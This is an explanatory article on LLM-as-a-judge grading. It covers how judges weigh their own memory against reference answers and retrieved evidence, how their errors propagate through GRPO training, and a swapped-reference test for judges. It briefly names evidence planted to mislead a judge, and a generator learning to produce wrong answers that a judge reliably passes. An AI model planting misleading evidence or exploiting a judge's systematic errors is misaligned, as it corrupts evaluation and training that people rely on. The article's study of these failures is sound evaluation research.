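# What an automated judge should do when retrieved evidence contradicts its own knowledge

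## How an automated judge reaches a verdict, and how the verdict trains a generator

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to produce text. People use these models to answer questions and, increasingly, to grade the answers. A model that grades an answer is called an automated judge, and the model that wrote the answer is called the generator. The judge reads a question and the generator's answer, then returns a pass or fail, a score, or a preference between two answers.

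Automated judges came into use because the older ways of grading were slow or crude. Human graders understand meaning but cost money and disagree with one another, as *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) recounts, while automatic metrics that match an answer against a fixed text are cheap but cope badly with open-ended writing. A language model can follow written marking instructions at machine speed. Its grades are now used to rank models, filter training data and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and shifts towards whatever scores well. A judge that supplies this reward is called a reward model. Using judges for training is still uncommon in medicine. Of the 49 articles covered by *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 37 used the judge purely to assess outputs and three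 used its scores to guide training. Wrong grades have a different effect in training because the generator learns from them, whereas in evaluation they make the reported results less accurate.

### What a judge goes by

You et al. write the basic setup as *ŷ = J(x, C)*, where *x* is the answer being judged, *C* is any material supplied with it, and *ŷ* is the verdict. Most of what follows depends on *C*.

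If *C* holds only the question and some marking instructions, the judge grades from memory. This memory is called parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state using only its weights (the numbers set during training). It is enough to mark "Budapest" right as the capital of Hungary.

*C* may instead include a reference answer, supplied as correct, so the judge only has to compare the response with it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, gives the standard reason for using a model to do this: "1/2" and "0.5" are the same answer, but a program that compares strings may not treat them as equal. This method requires a reference answer that exists and stays correct. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) checked benchmark questions about fast-moving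 facts and attributed 86% of the annotation errors to changes in the world. In 76%, the correct answer had changed since annotators wrote it down.

Finally, the judge may use retrieved evidence, meaning text it receives at grading time, such as search results, documents or records. Someone may supply this text, or the judge may run its own searches.

Developers added search to fill two gaps in models' memory. The first is that facts change after training. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, and *RealFactBench* (2025) found a sharp decline in fact-checking performance on claims from after the models' cutoffs. Changes of office are a typical case. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) built part of a benchmark from them, including Anne Hidalgo's departure as mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026. A model with an earlier cutoff will keep naming Hidalgo as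 mayor unless it searches. Newer models have later cutoffs, but facts keep changing after those dates too.

The other gap is in knowledge of rare subjects. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored how far the references were real and relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model they tested, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has 32. From a curve fitted to their results, they estimated that a model would need roughly 50 trillion parameters, some thirty times DeepSeek's size, to reach 0.90 on the rural topic. That estimate extends the curve far beyond the models tested and concerns only references, so it is best read as "much bigger than anything tested". It is less doubtful that models retain less about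 rare subjects, since *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness for rare entities, niche expertise and languages with little text online.

Search helps a good deal. Hu and colleagues ran thirteen models on fast-changing questions with and without it, and all thirteen improved overall; the best, GPT-5.4, went from 48.6% to 70.1%. In fact-checking, *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists GPT-4o at 53.2% accuracy with no evidence, against 72.4% for InFact, a system that runs the same model over stored web documents. (InFact differs from the bare model in more than its documents, so not all of that gap is the evidence.)

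Still, GPT-5.4 got three questions in ten wrong with web access. In the two leading systems, most failures came after retrieval: the model had the page with the answer but relied on a different one, often one that was out of date or answered a slightly different question. Models can also fail because they don't search for the relevant fact. Phukan and colleagues compared direct questions, such as whether a named person still holds an office, with requests that depended on the same fact without mentioning it. With each model's own search tool and high reasoning effort, median accuracy was lower on the indirect requests, by 15 points for people who had left office and 27.5 points for people who had died. In more than half of the failures, the model made no direct search to check the fact. These models were answering rather than grading, but a judge that is sure of its memory has the same reason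 not to search.

### Alvarez and Baker

Take an invented case. The question is who heads a certain company. The judge remembers Alvarez. The generator answers Baker. The judge runs a search, and one of four things happens:

- (a) it finds a page reporting that Baker took over in March, which is true;
- (b) it finds a page naming Baker that is simply mistaken, and Alvarez still runs the company;
- (c) it finds nothing on the matter;
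- (d) it finds a page naming Baker that somebody planted there to mislead the judge, and Alvarez still runs the company.

Two simple policies suggest themselves, which are to trust memory always or to trust the evidence always. Here is how they fare.

| Search result | Actual head | Judge that always trusts memory | Judge that always trusts evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Correct page naming Baker | Baker | Fails a right answer | Passes a right answer |
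| (b) Mistaken page naming Baker | Alvarez | Fails a wrong answer | Passes a wrong answer |
| (c) Nothing | Either | Fails the answer, rightly or wrongly | Has nothing to go on |
| (d) Planted page naming Baker | Alvarez | Fails a wrong answer | Passes a wrong answer |

A judge that trusts its memory will be wrong when Baker really has taken over, and a judge that trusts the page will be wrong when the page is mistaken or planted. The true, mistaken and planted pages could be identical word for word, so a judge that knows only that it remembers Alvarez and has read Baker cannot tell them apart, however well it reasons. It also needs to consider who published the page and when, what other pages contain, and how likely a change of boss was in the first place.

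In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give a real example. Argentina were football's world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that final should defer to a prompt that reports the result. They add that deferring to the prompt is usually, but not always, desirable, because it also exposes a model to false statements that an attacker has inserted there.

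### Three kinds of conflict and four verdicts

Researchers call such contradictions knowledge conflicts and classify them by the source of each side. When the judge's weights encode Alvarez and the retrieved page has Baker, the conflict is between memory and evidence.

If the search had returned two pages, one naming each person, the conflict would be between two pieces of evidence. One page might be old or false, or "head" might mean the chair on one page and the chief executive on the other. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts these conflicts into six types (misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity). It tests seven models on 5,781 samples and finds that all seven still fall short.

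A model's memory can also conflict with itself. The model may answer "Alvarez" to one wording of the question and "Baker" to another, mainly because its training data contained both, according to *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026). A judge may therefore have no single remembered answer about a company that changed hands shortly before the training cutoff. This is easy to overlook when designing a judge, because "what the judge remembers" sounds like a single fact.

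A judge that consults evidence also needs more than pass and fail to describe what it found. The usual vocabulary comes from fact-checking. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, collected 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined, and gave each claim one of four verdicts:

- *supported*: the evidence backs the claim;
- *refuted*: the evidence contradicts it;
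- *not enough evidence*: there is too little to do either;
- *conflicting evidence*: some of the evidence backs the claim and some contradicts it.

The full name of the last category is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", and it also covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context.

These labels describe how a claim relates to the evidence, not whether it is true. If the page says Baker heads the company, a judge relying only on that page will label the claim "supported", even if the page is mistaken or planted. If the search finds nothing, the label is "not enough evidence", whoever heads the company. People also sometimes disagree on the labels. When a second set of annotators relabeled 100 of the claims, agreement was 0.619 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

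In the training portion of the dataset, 56.8% of claims are refuted, 9.2% lack evidence and 6.4% have conflicting evidence. Those proportions reflect what journalists choose to check, so they are a poor guide to the mix a judge would find in a generator's answers. Training also requires a number for each answer. Supported and refuted convert easily to 1 and 0, but there is no obvious number for claims that lack evidence or have conflicting evidence.

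### How the grade changes the generator

Several training algorithms can use a judge's grades. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its steps are simple enough to work through by hand.

1. The generator receives a question and produces several answers. Its output is partly random, so the answers differ. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question; Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, who trained small models on medical and scientific questions with a language model as judge, used eight.
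2. The judge grades each answer, and the grade becomes a reward, say 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the generator's weights. Answers with a positive advantage, those above the group's average, become more likely, and answers below it become less likely. A limit on the size of each step stops the generator from lurching.
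5. The cycle repeats with new questions.

Suppose Baker did take over in March. The generator produces eight answers, six naming Alvarez and two naming Baker. A judge that always relies on its memory passes the six and fails the two. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each Alvarez answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each Baker answer about −1.73. The update makes the correct answer less likely. If the judge instead accepts the correct page, each Baker answer gets about +1.73 and each Alvarez answer about −0.58. The advantages depend only on the judge's verdicts, so the generator learns to give the answers the judge passes, regardless of who runs the company.

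Because only differences within the group count, a group in which every answer gets the same reward gives no learning signal. Zhang and colleagues track how often this happens. If all eight answers were Baker and the judge wrongly failed them all, every advantage would be zero and the mistake would do no direct damage on that question. Such mistakes do damage while the generator is still giving a mix of answers. More generally, how informative the advantage is depends on the size of the group and how varied its rewards are, according to *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the update step.

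### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it fails. (The literature on training mostly uses "false positive" and "false negative".) The rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Gupta and Joshi report that one language-model judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems. If that judge marked 100 answers of which only 20 were right, it would pass about 17 right answers and about 27 wrong ones, so most of the answers it rewarded would be wrong.

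Judges differ in whether they more often accept bad answers or reject good ones. The same review cites a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, with a false acceptance rate of 2.0% and a false rejection rate of 39.2%. Smith and colleagues' study of memory used another strict judge, a reference checker that searches scholarly databases. Compared with 301 human ratings, it never certified a fabricated paper, but it failed to confirm 17 of the 153 that people had rated as real, a false rejection rate of 11%. All 17 references had some defect, such as a wrong year or a garbled title, so the checker's failure to confirm them was partly due to errors in the answers.

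Each simple policy can both reject right answers and accept wrong ones. If Baker really has replaced Alvarez as leader, a judge that always trusts its memory rejects "Baker" and accepts "Alvarez" from any generator that is equally out of date. If the retrieved page is mistaken or planted, a judge that always trusts evidence accepts "Baker" and rejects "Alvarez". These errors are systematic, meaning that the judge would make them on the same answers each time the question came up with the same evidence. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether errors are systematic matters more than how often they occur, because random errors mostly slow learning down, whereas a generator can learn to produce the wrong answers that a judge reliably accepts.

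## Decide what the verdict is measured against

Suppose the question about the company comes with a reference answer, Alvarez, which somebody wrote before March. The generator answers Baker, and the judge's search finds the correct page reporting that Baker took over. Whether the judge should pass the answer depends on what its designer wants a pass to mean. There are three candidates:

- *Agreement with a reference answer.* The answer passes if it means the same as the reference. The judge should set aside what it remembers about the company, though it still needs general knowledge to see that two wordings match.
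- *Support by supplied documents.* The answer passes if the documents back it. Here too the judge should set its memory aside. This suits summaries, or a customer-service system that has to follow its company's own policy.
- *Truth.* The answer passes if it is correct. References and documents are then only evidence, and so is the judge's memory, which the judge should weigh along with the rest.

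This is the verdict that "Baker" ought to get under each standard:

| Search result | Actual head | Reference answer "Alvarez" | Supplied documents | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Correct page naming Baker | Baker | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| (b) Mistaken page naming Baker | Alvarez | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| (c) Nothing | Either | Fail | Not enough evidence | Pass only if Baker is the head |
| (d) Planted page naming Baker | Alvarez | Fail | Pass | Fail |

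The reference column is the same in every case because it doesn't depend on the search. In the documents column, when the judge passes "Baker" in (b) and (d), the error comes from the documents, not the judge. The truth standard is the hardest of the three to apply because it is the only one that requires the judge to tell a good page from a bad one.

Checking an answer against a reference and checking it against the facts give different verdicts often enough to matter. For *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) drew 998 answers from a collection whose labels record agreement with references, and had annotators look up the facts for 400 of them. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled wrong were factually correct, but only about 4% of those labeled right were false. A match with a reference is therefore good evidence that an answer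 is true, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is false.

Documents have gaps too. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automated checker refuted 606 claims by comparing them with a set of cardiology guidelines. An audit found that 284 did contradict the guidelines and that 235 were the checker's own errors. Another 50 were correct according to an outside source and the guidelines did not contradict them, while 37 followed a different version of the guidelines. For those last 87, about one in seven, the choice of documents mattered as much as the claim. (Many of the 606 were repeats of the same claim, so the proportions are rough.)

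### Can a judge set its memory aside?

Two of the three standards require it, and models are not good at it. In *Task Matters* (2025, since revised to include GPT-5.2), Sun, Bai and Dredze measured the problem across different kinds of task. They first identified each model's beliefs, keeping only those that held up across several wordings of the question. They then prepared passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, the plausible passage gave the planet's gravity as the cause and the absurd one gave a dance party.

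| Task | What the model should use | What conflict did |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a sentence from the passage | Neither memory nor understanding of the subject | Very little |
| Answer from the passage only | The passage | Every model did worse; GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points on absurd passages |
| Answer from memory, with the passage as a distraction | Memory | GPT-5.2 fell from 89.2% to 33.7% on plausible passages and 71.8% on absurd ones |
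| Give both the passage's answer and the remembered one | Both | Every model did worse |
| Answer from two passages that disagree | Both passages | GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was absurd |

GPT-5.2's memory interfered when it was supposed to use only the passage, and plausible passages misled it when it was supposed to use only its memory. Making the instructions stronger or weaker changed its scores, but both problems remained. Adding an explanation to a contradicting passage improved its performance on the passage-only task but worsened it on the memory-only task, so a prompt that suits one standard can be wrong for another.

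Grading against a reference resembles the passage-only task. In a small test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o and human annotators graded the same 50 answers against references. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans and 0.90 between the humans. One question was whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist, and the reference was "Yes". The graded answer agreed, but it also recommended sandpaper and motor oil, as did the passage it was based on. GPT-4o failed it for giving dangerous advice, which is correct if the standard is truth but a mistake if the standard is the reference.

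They also suggest that the bias "may be amplified" in stronger models, but this is a conjecture, since GPT-4o was the only judge in the test. They reason that GPT-5.2 had the most firmly held beliefs and that its accuracy fell furthest on the memory-only task. The second reason is, if anything, evidence against the conjecture, because a model that follows a passage when told to use its memory is too ready to believe what it reads. There is also more direct evidence against it, at least for OpenAI's models. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped correct references for false ones in *Judging Against the Reference*, GPT-4o lost up to 48.7 points of accuracy and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8.

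*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, the main test for the document standard. It contains 2,000 pairs of answers with accompanying documents. The judge has to treat the documents as authoritative and choose the better answer. It should first check whether refusing to answer was appropriate, then compare the answers on faithfulness to the documents, completeness and conciseness, in that order. The judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it chooses correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

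The best of the 20 models, OpenAI's o1, averaged 55.3%. That average understates how well it checked facts, because it includes a score of 15.3% for picking the more concise of two answers to a question. On faithfulness in question answering, it scored 84.4%. More worryingly, when the documents didn't contain the answer, o1 preferred a refusal to an invented answer only 48.4% of the time. When they did, it correctly preferred the real answer to a refusal 96.0% of the time. Skywork-70B, a model trained to judge, scored 11.2% and 82.4% on the same two tests. If a judge like that were used to train another model, it would often reward invented answers over refusals when the documents didn't contain the answer.

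Some of the correct choices were also made for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations that six of the judges gave, and accuracy was about 20 points lower when a choice counted as correct only if the judge had also used the right criterion. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well do better.

### Judging without a reference

If the standard is truth and the judge has neither a reference answer nor documents, it must rely on its memory and tends to be lenient. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding the reference to the prompt flipped up to 85% of the correct/incorrect decisions in the most extreme settings. Where human grades were available, the changes generally brought the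 judge closer to them. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports the same leniency in numerical ratings, which cluster near the top of the scale.

A likely cause is that the judge does not know the answer either. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked finance professionals to write questions and reference answers and to grade six models' responses. They added some mathematics and reasoning questions from the older benchmark MT-Bench. Without a reference, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. With an expert's reference, the figures were 0.59 and 0.81. Having GPT-4o write its own reference first did not help on the questions it had got wrong, where agreement was 0.13.

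The consequences are worse when most answers are wrong. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), six systems produced 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells, and only 20.4% were right. Two small judges, of 8 and 14 billion parameters, could not tell right answers from wrong ones without a reference, and withholding the reference made more difference than the choice of model.

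When a judge has no reference answer, retrieved documents make up much of the lost accuracy. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge with and without each on the same 500 pairs, using balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. The judge scored 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with documents and 0.919 with a reference. Part of the reference's advantage was mechanical, because the right answers repeated the reference. On a separate set of 310 summaries, a reference summary led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. It seems sensible to conclude, as the paper does, that a reference helps when there is one acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. A reference is therefore a good standard for a name or a quantity but a poor one for a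 summary.

### When the reference is wrong

Even when a question has only one acceptable answer, the reference answer may be wrong. The error rate varies widely between benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred model, cites an audit of fourteen Arabic benchmarks that removed up to 3.1% of the items in each, and an estimate that wrong references cap scores on ArabicMMLU at about 96%. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors in a tax benchmark to the program that generated its references, which left out a rule that one amount cannot fall below zero. Restoring the rule changed 27 of 300 references. GPT-4 wrote the references in the part of MT-Bench that Krumdick and colleagues used, and 15 of the 40 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

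Defects are even more common in very hard questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked at 202 physics questions from the same exam. The benchmark had marked GPT-5.6-Sol wrong on every attempt at 98 of them. Physicists checked those 98 and found that the question or its reference answer was defective in 86, and that the model was actually wrong on only 8. That makes about 43% of the 202 questions defective, and possibly more, because nobody checked the other 104.

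Krumdick and colleagues edited correct references so that the final answer was false, then gave them to five judges. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement with the experts was 0.69 with correct references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with false ones. The judges mostly followed the false reference and marked right answers wrong. Occasionally a judge noticed the error and overruled the reference, which is correct if verdicts are measured against the truth but counts as a mistake if they are measured against the reference.

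There is a good case for having the judge follow the reference anyway. If it grades every answer against the same reference, the scores of two generators stay comparable. If it overrules references, gaps in its own knowledge affect the scores, and those gaps change whenever somebody replaces the judge. Following the references also keeps their errors in one place, where people can correct them. In the tax benchmark, repairing one line of a program corrected 27 references, whereas a judge's overrulings would be scattered through its individual verdicts.

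The judge may also be the one that is wrong. Suppose 97% of references are right, the judge's own answers are right 90% of the time, and the two make mistakes independently. The judge is right and the reference wrong on 2.7% of questions (0.90 × 0.03), while the reverse is true on 9.7% (0.10 × 0.97). A judge that overruled every reference it disagreed with would therefore introduce over three times as many errors as it corrected. If references are right 60% of the time and the judge 80%, the figures become 32% and 12%, and overruling corrects more errors than it introduces. In general, if the judge's accuracy is *j* and the references' is *r*, overruling helps when *j*(1 − *r*) > *r*(1 − *j*), which simplifies to *j* > *r*. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because people and models both struggle with hard questions, but the two accuracies are still the right things to compare.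 References are more accurate than the judge on ordinary benchmarks, but the judge may now be more accurate on some of the hardest ones.

Comparability is also worth less than it sounds, because wrong references cost a generator more the more often it is right. After Ansari and colleagues removed the defective physics questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 6 points to 14. (Some of that growth comes from the selection, since they examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had supposedly failed.)

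The strongest objection to following the reference comes from training, where a judge that follows a wrong reference rewards false answers. Suppose the reference still names Alvarez after Baker has taken over, and the generator answers Baker six times and Alvarez twice. A judge that follows the reference passes only the two Alvarez answers, so the update pushes the generator back towards a name it had mostly stopped giving. Ansari and colleagues warn that optimising for flawed benchmarks can reinforce incorrect behaviour in this way, though they ran no training experiment.

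A wrong reference does more damage if the generator sometimes agrees with it. If the reference contains a misprint that no model would produce, all eight answers fail and there is no learning signal. An outdated fact or a popular misconception is more dangerous because some answers will match it. Hu and colleagues checked benchmarks on fast-moving subjects and found that outdated facts are the usual problem.

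### Grade by the reference, flag the disagreement

As a compromise, the judge can return a verdict that follows the reference, plus a separate note when the reference appears wrong. The scores stay comparable, and a person can look into the notes. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a working version that doesn't assume in advance whether the judge or the human label is wrong. A disagreement between them may lead to a corrected label, a clearer guideline or a better judge. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) applies a similar procedure to errors in medical text, sending disputed cases to medical experts or fact-checkers, because a good detector can look poor when the reference labels are incomplete.

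Most flags will probably be false alarms. Automated signals flagged 462 questions in *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic scholarship. Experts corrected 112 and left the other 350 unchanged. About three false alarms for each real defect is tolerable when a person reviews every flag, but it would be unacceptable if each flag automatically reversed a verdict. Sorting the flags by the model's confidence might improve the ratio, since Zhai and colleagues found that confidence was strongly associated with defects in the question or reference.

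A flag helps the generator only if somebody acts on it before the weights change. The simplest precaution is to leave flagged questions out of training until a person has reviewed them. But if someone has already updated the reference to Baker and the judge's own answer is still Alvarez, the judge will flag a correct reference, and the generator will miss a question that could have taught it something new. With a long backlog of reviews, training would drift towards the judge's existing answers.

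Feng and colleagues take a different route with a grader called FactForm, which trusts a reference only when the answer matches it. A match scores 1. Otherwise the grader consults evidence that it retrieved using the question alone, so that the answer cannot influence the search, and gives 1 if the evidence supports the answer and 0 if it contradicts it. Only when the answer differs from the reference and the evidence is silent does the judge's memory decide, with scores of 0.75 for "correct", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "incorrect". (Partial matches and a few other cases have scores of their own.)

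On fresh answers, FactForm took an average of 0.082 points off right answers, while three judges that saw only the references took off 0.161 to 0.198. It gave wrong answers 0.073 on average, compared with 0.027 from the strictest of those judges, so it rejected fewer right answers but was somewhat more lenient toward wrong ones. With an outdated reference and a correct page, FactForm would give nearly full marks to both Alvarez and Baker, unless its separate check for factual errors caught the error in Alvarez. If it didn't, all eight answers in the group would earn about the same reward. Training would then stop pushing the generator toward the false answer, but wouldn't teach it the correct one until the reference was corrected.

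## Test whether the judge follows its memory or the evidence

Whichever standard a designer chooses, somebody has to check that the judge applies it, using questions on which the judge's memory and the evidence disagree. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because memory and evidence agree on most questions, and on those a judge that ignores the evidence reaches the same verdicts as one that follows it.

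### The swapped-reference test

Lee and colleagues built such a test by giving judges deliberately wrong references. A designer can repeat it on a new judge in five steps. Suppose Alvarez still runs the company and the judge knows it.

1. Ask the judge the question in a fresh conversation, with no reference or documents, and record its answer.
2. Choose a false substitute for the reference, of the same type as the original, such as Baker. Keep the question only if the judge's own answer differs from the substitute.
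3. Write two answers to be graded, each a full sentence, one naming Alvarez and one naming Baker.
4. Have the judge grade both answers against both references. An answer should pass if it matches the reference in front of the judge and fail otherwise, so "Baker" should pass when the reference is Baker.
5. Work out the share of correct verdicts with the original references, then with the substituted ones. The first figure minus the second is the accuracy gap.

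Lee and colleagues ran this test on thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. They took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and PopQA (facts about more and less famous subjects), and 452 from FreshQA, where some of the answers change over time. They used two main kinds of substitute. A random substitute was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, and a plausible one was a believable mistake written by GPT-5. For a question about the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, where the original answer was Gianluigi Buffon, the random substitute was Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and the plausible one was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

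On SciQ with random substitutes, GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.5% with the original references and 49.8% with the substituted ones, a gap of 48.7 points.

### What the gap hides

A judge that relied purely on memory would score 0% on the substituted half, because it would fail every answer that matched the reference and pass every one that didn't. A judge that passed or failed everything would score 50%, so GPT-4o's 49.8% doesn't necessarily mean that it followed its memory about half the time. To tell these cases apart, a designer needs the judge's pass rates for answers that match the reference and for answers that don't. The first four rows below are hypothetical judges, and the rest are results on SciQ with random substitutes.

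| Judge | Passes the answer matching the substituted reference | Passes the original answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows only the reference | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Follows only its memory | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fails everything | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Passes everything | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | 35.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 76.0% | 58.3% |
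| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o marked about 86% of the answers wrong, whichever name they gave. It graded as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its memory, which neither answer could do. Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to over-reliance on memory. That partly fits GPT-4o, which rejected answers that plainly matched the reference because they contradicted its memory. But it rarely accepted the answers that matched its memory either. Qwen-2.5-72B behaved more like a judge that follows its memory. The small reasoning model mostly accepted answers that agreed with either the reference or its memory.

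These differences affect what a generator learns in training. Suppose someone updates the reference answer from "Alvarez" to "Baker", and the judge treats the new name as it would a random substitute. A judge like GPT-4o would fail most of the eight answers and pass the two names about equally often, so training would not consistently favor either one. Qwen-2.5-72B would reward "Alvarez" more often than "Baker" and so train the generator to give the outdated name. The small reasoning model would reward both names, with a slight preference for "Baker".

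Step 2 also needs to be stricter if the test is meant to show when the judge follows its memory. It ensures that the judge's own answer isn't the substitute, but not that it matches the original. GPT-4o's own answer differed from the original reference on 355 of the 1,000 PopQA questions. Dropping such questions leaves those where the two match, and about 400 of these are enough to estimate each pass rate to within five percentage points.

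### Which judges had large gaps

With random substitutes on SciQ, GPT-5 had the smallest gap of the thirteen judges, at 2.3 points. The other twelve had gaps between 13.8 and 59.8 points. The next best was the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, which its developers trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Its gap was 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version.

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no less vulnerable, but their figures only partly support this. The table shows the gap with random substitutes for the smallest and largest model in each of four series.

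| Series | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8B to 70B | 30.8 to 27.6 | 48.0 to 41.1 | 19.5 to 13.6 | 27.4 to 23.9 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7B to 72B | 23.7 to 24.2 | 42.3 to 57.6 | 15.0 to 7.3 | 23.3 to 16.2 |
| Qwen-3, 4B to 30B | 23.7 to 28.9 | 44.3 to 49.3 | 11.9 to 13.0 | 23.2 to 28.4 |
| Qwen-3 reasoning, 4B to 30B | 14.6 to 7.2 | 40.0 to 13.8 | 3.4 to 1.9 | 10.5 to 3.8 |

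Among ordinary models, larger size helped a little in one series, hurt in another, and both helped and hurt in the third. In the reasoning series, the larger model had a much smaller gap on all four datasets. This is only one pair of models, so the evidence is suggestive at best, but "scale does not help" is too strong a conclusion.

Newer models have superseded all thirteen judges, including GPT-5. The results for GPT-5 and the larger reasoning model are probably the better guide to what a designer would use today, so a current judge may well pass this test. But results varied so widely among judges of the same generation that it would be unwise to assume it will.

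The gap also depended on the question. Every judge did worse when the substitute was one of the 50 most-viewed people on Wikipedia than when it was one of the 50 least-viewed in the same pool. A judge can rule out Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, but it may have no information about an obscure person. Gaps were larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, presumably because the judges' knowledge of unchanging facts was more firmly established.

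As a control, Lee and colleagues also took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the substitute. On NQ-Open, the gap in accuracy between original and substitute references almost disappeared. Lee and colleagues take this to show that judges can grade properly when the reference agrees with them. The original references contradicted the judge on these questions, yet accuracy against them was nearly as high. True references that correct a judge may therefore cause much less trouble than false ones. However, some of the contradictions were slight (one original reference was "separationism" and the judge's answer was "secularism"), and a judge probably has little confidence in the answers it gets wrong.

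### Does prompting help?

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to use only the reference. Lee and colleagues did this in GPT-4o's prompt, which also warned that the reference might differ from the model's own knowledge. On SciQ, this cut the gap from 48.7 to 34.1 points with random substitutes, but only from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones. The gap shrank on every dataset, though most of it remained. Showing the judge worked examples of swapped references helped less, and made the results slightly worse with plausible substitutes.

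Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap on all four datasets when the substitutes were plausible. When they were random, it reduced the gap on PopQA from 27.1 to 15.7 points but increased it on the other three datasets, most sharply on SciQ, where it reached 66.2 points. Taking a majority vote over several rounds of reasoning did not fix this.

A gap of 66.2 means that accuracy with substituted references was at most 33.8%, well below the 50% a judge would get by failing every answer. If *m* is the pass rate for answers that match the reference and *o* is the pass rate for original answers, accuracy is (*m* + 1 − *o*)/2, so *o* must have exceeded *m* by at least 32 points. Reasoning changed GPT-4o from a judge that failed both answers into one that favored the answer it remembered.

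The judge's written reasoning shows how it came to override the reference. In one example, both the reference and the answer named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge wrote that the reference was wrong and the right answer was Shere Khan, and it marked the answer incorrect. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one, and found that the judge had overridden the reference in all 50. It isn't clear why prompted reasoning hurt GPT-4o while models trained to reason did better, since those models differ from GPT-4o in many other ways.

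The wording of the verdict may be part of the problem. The prompts all asked for the label "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT", so a judge given a false reference had to call a false statement correct. Asking whether the answer *matches the reference* would avoid this. A designer could easily try this change, though it may not solve the problem.

### The same model can be too trusting

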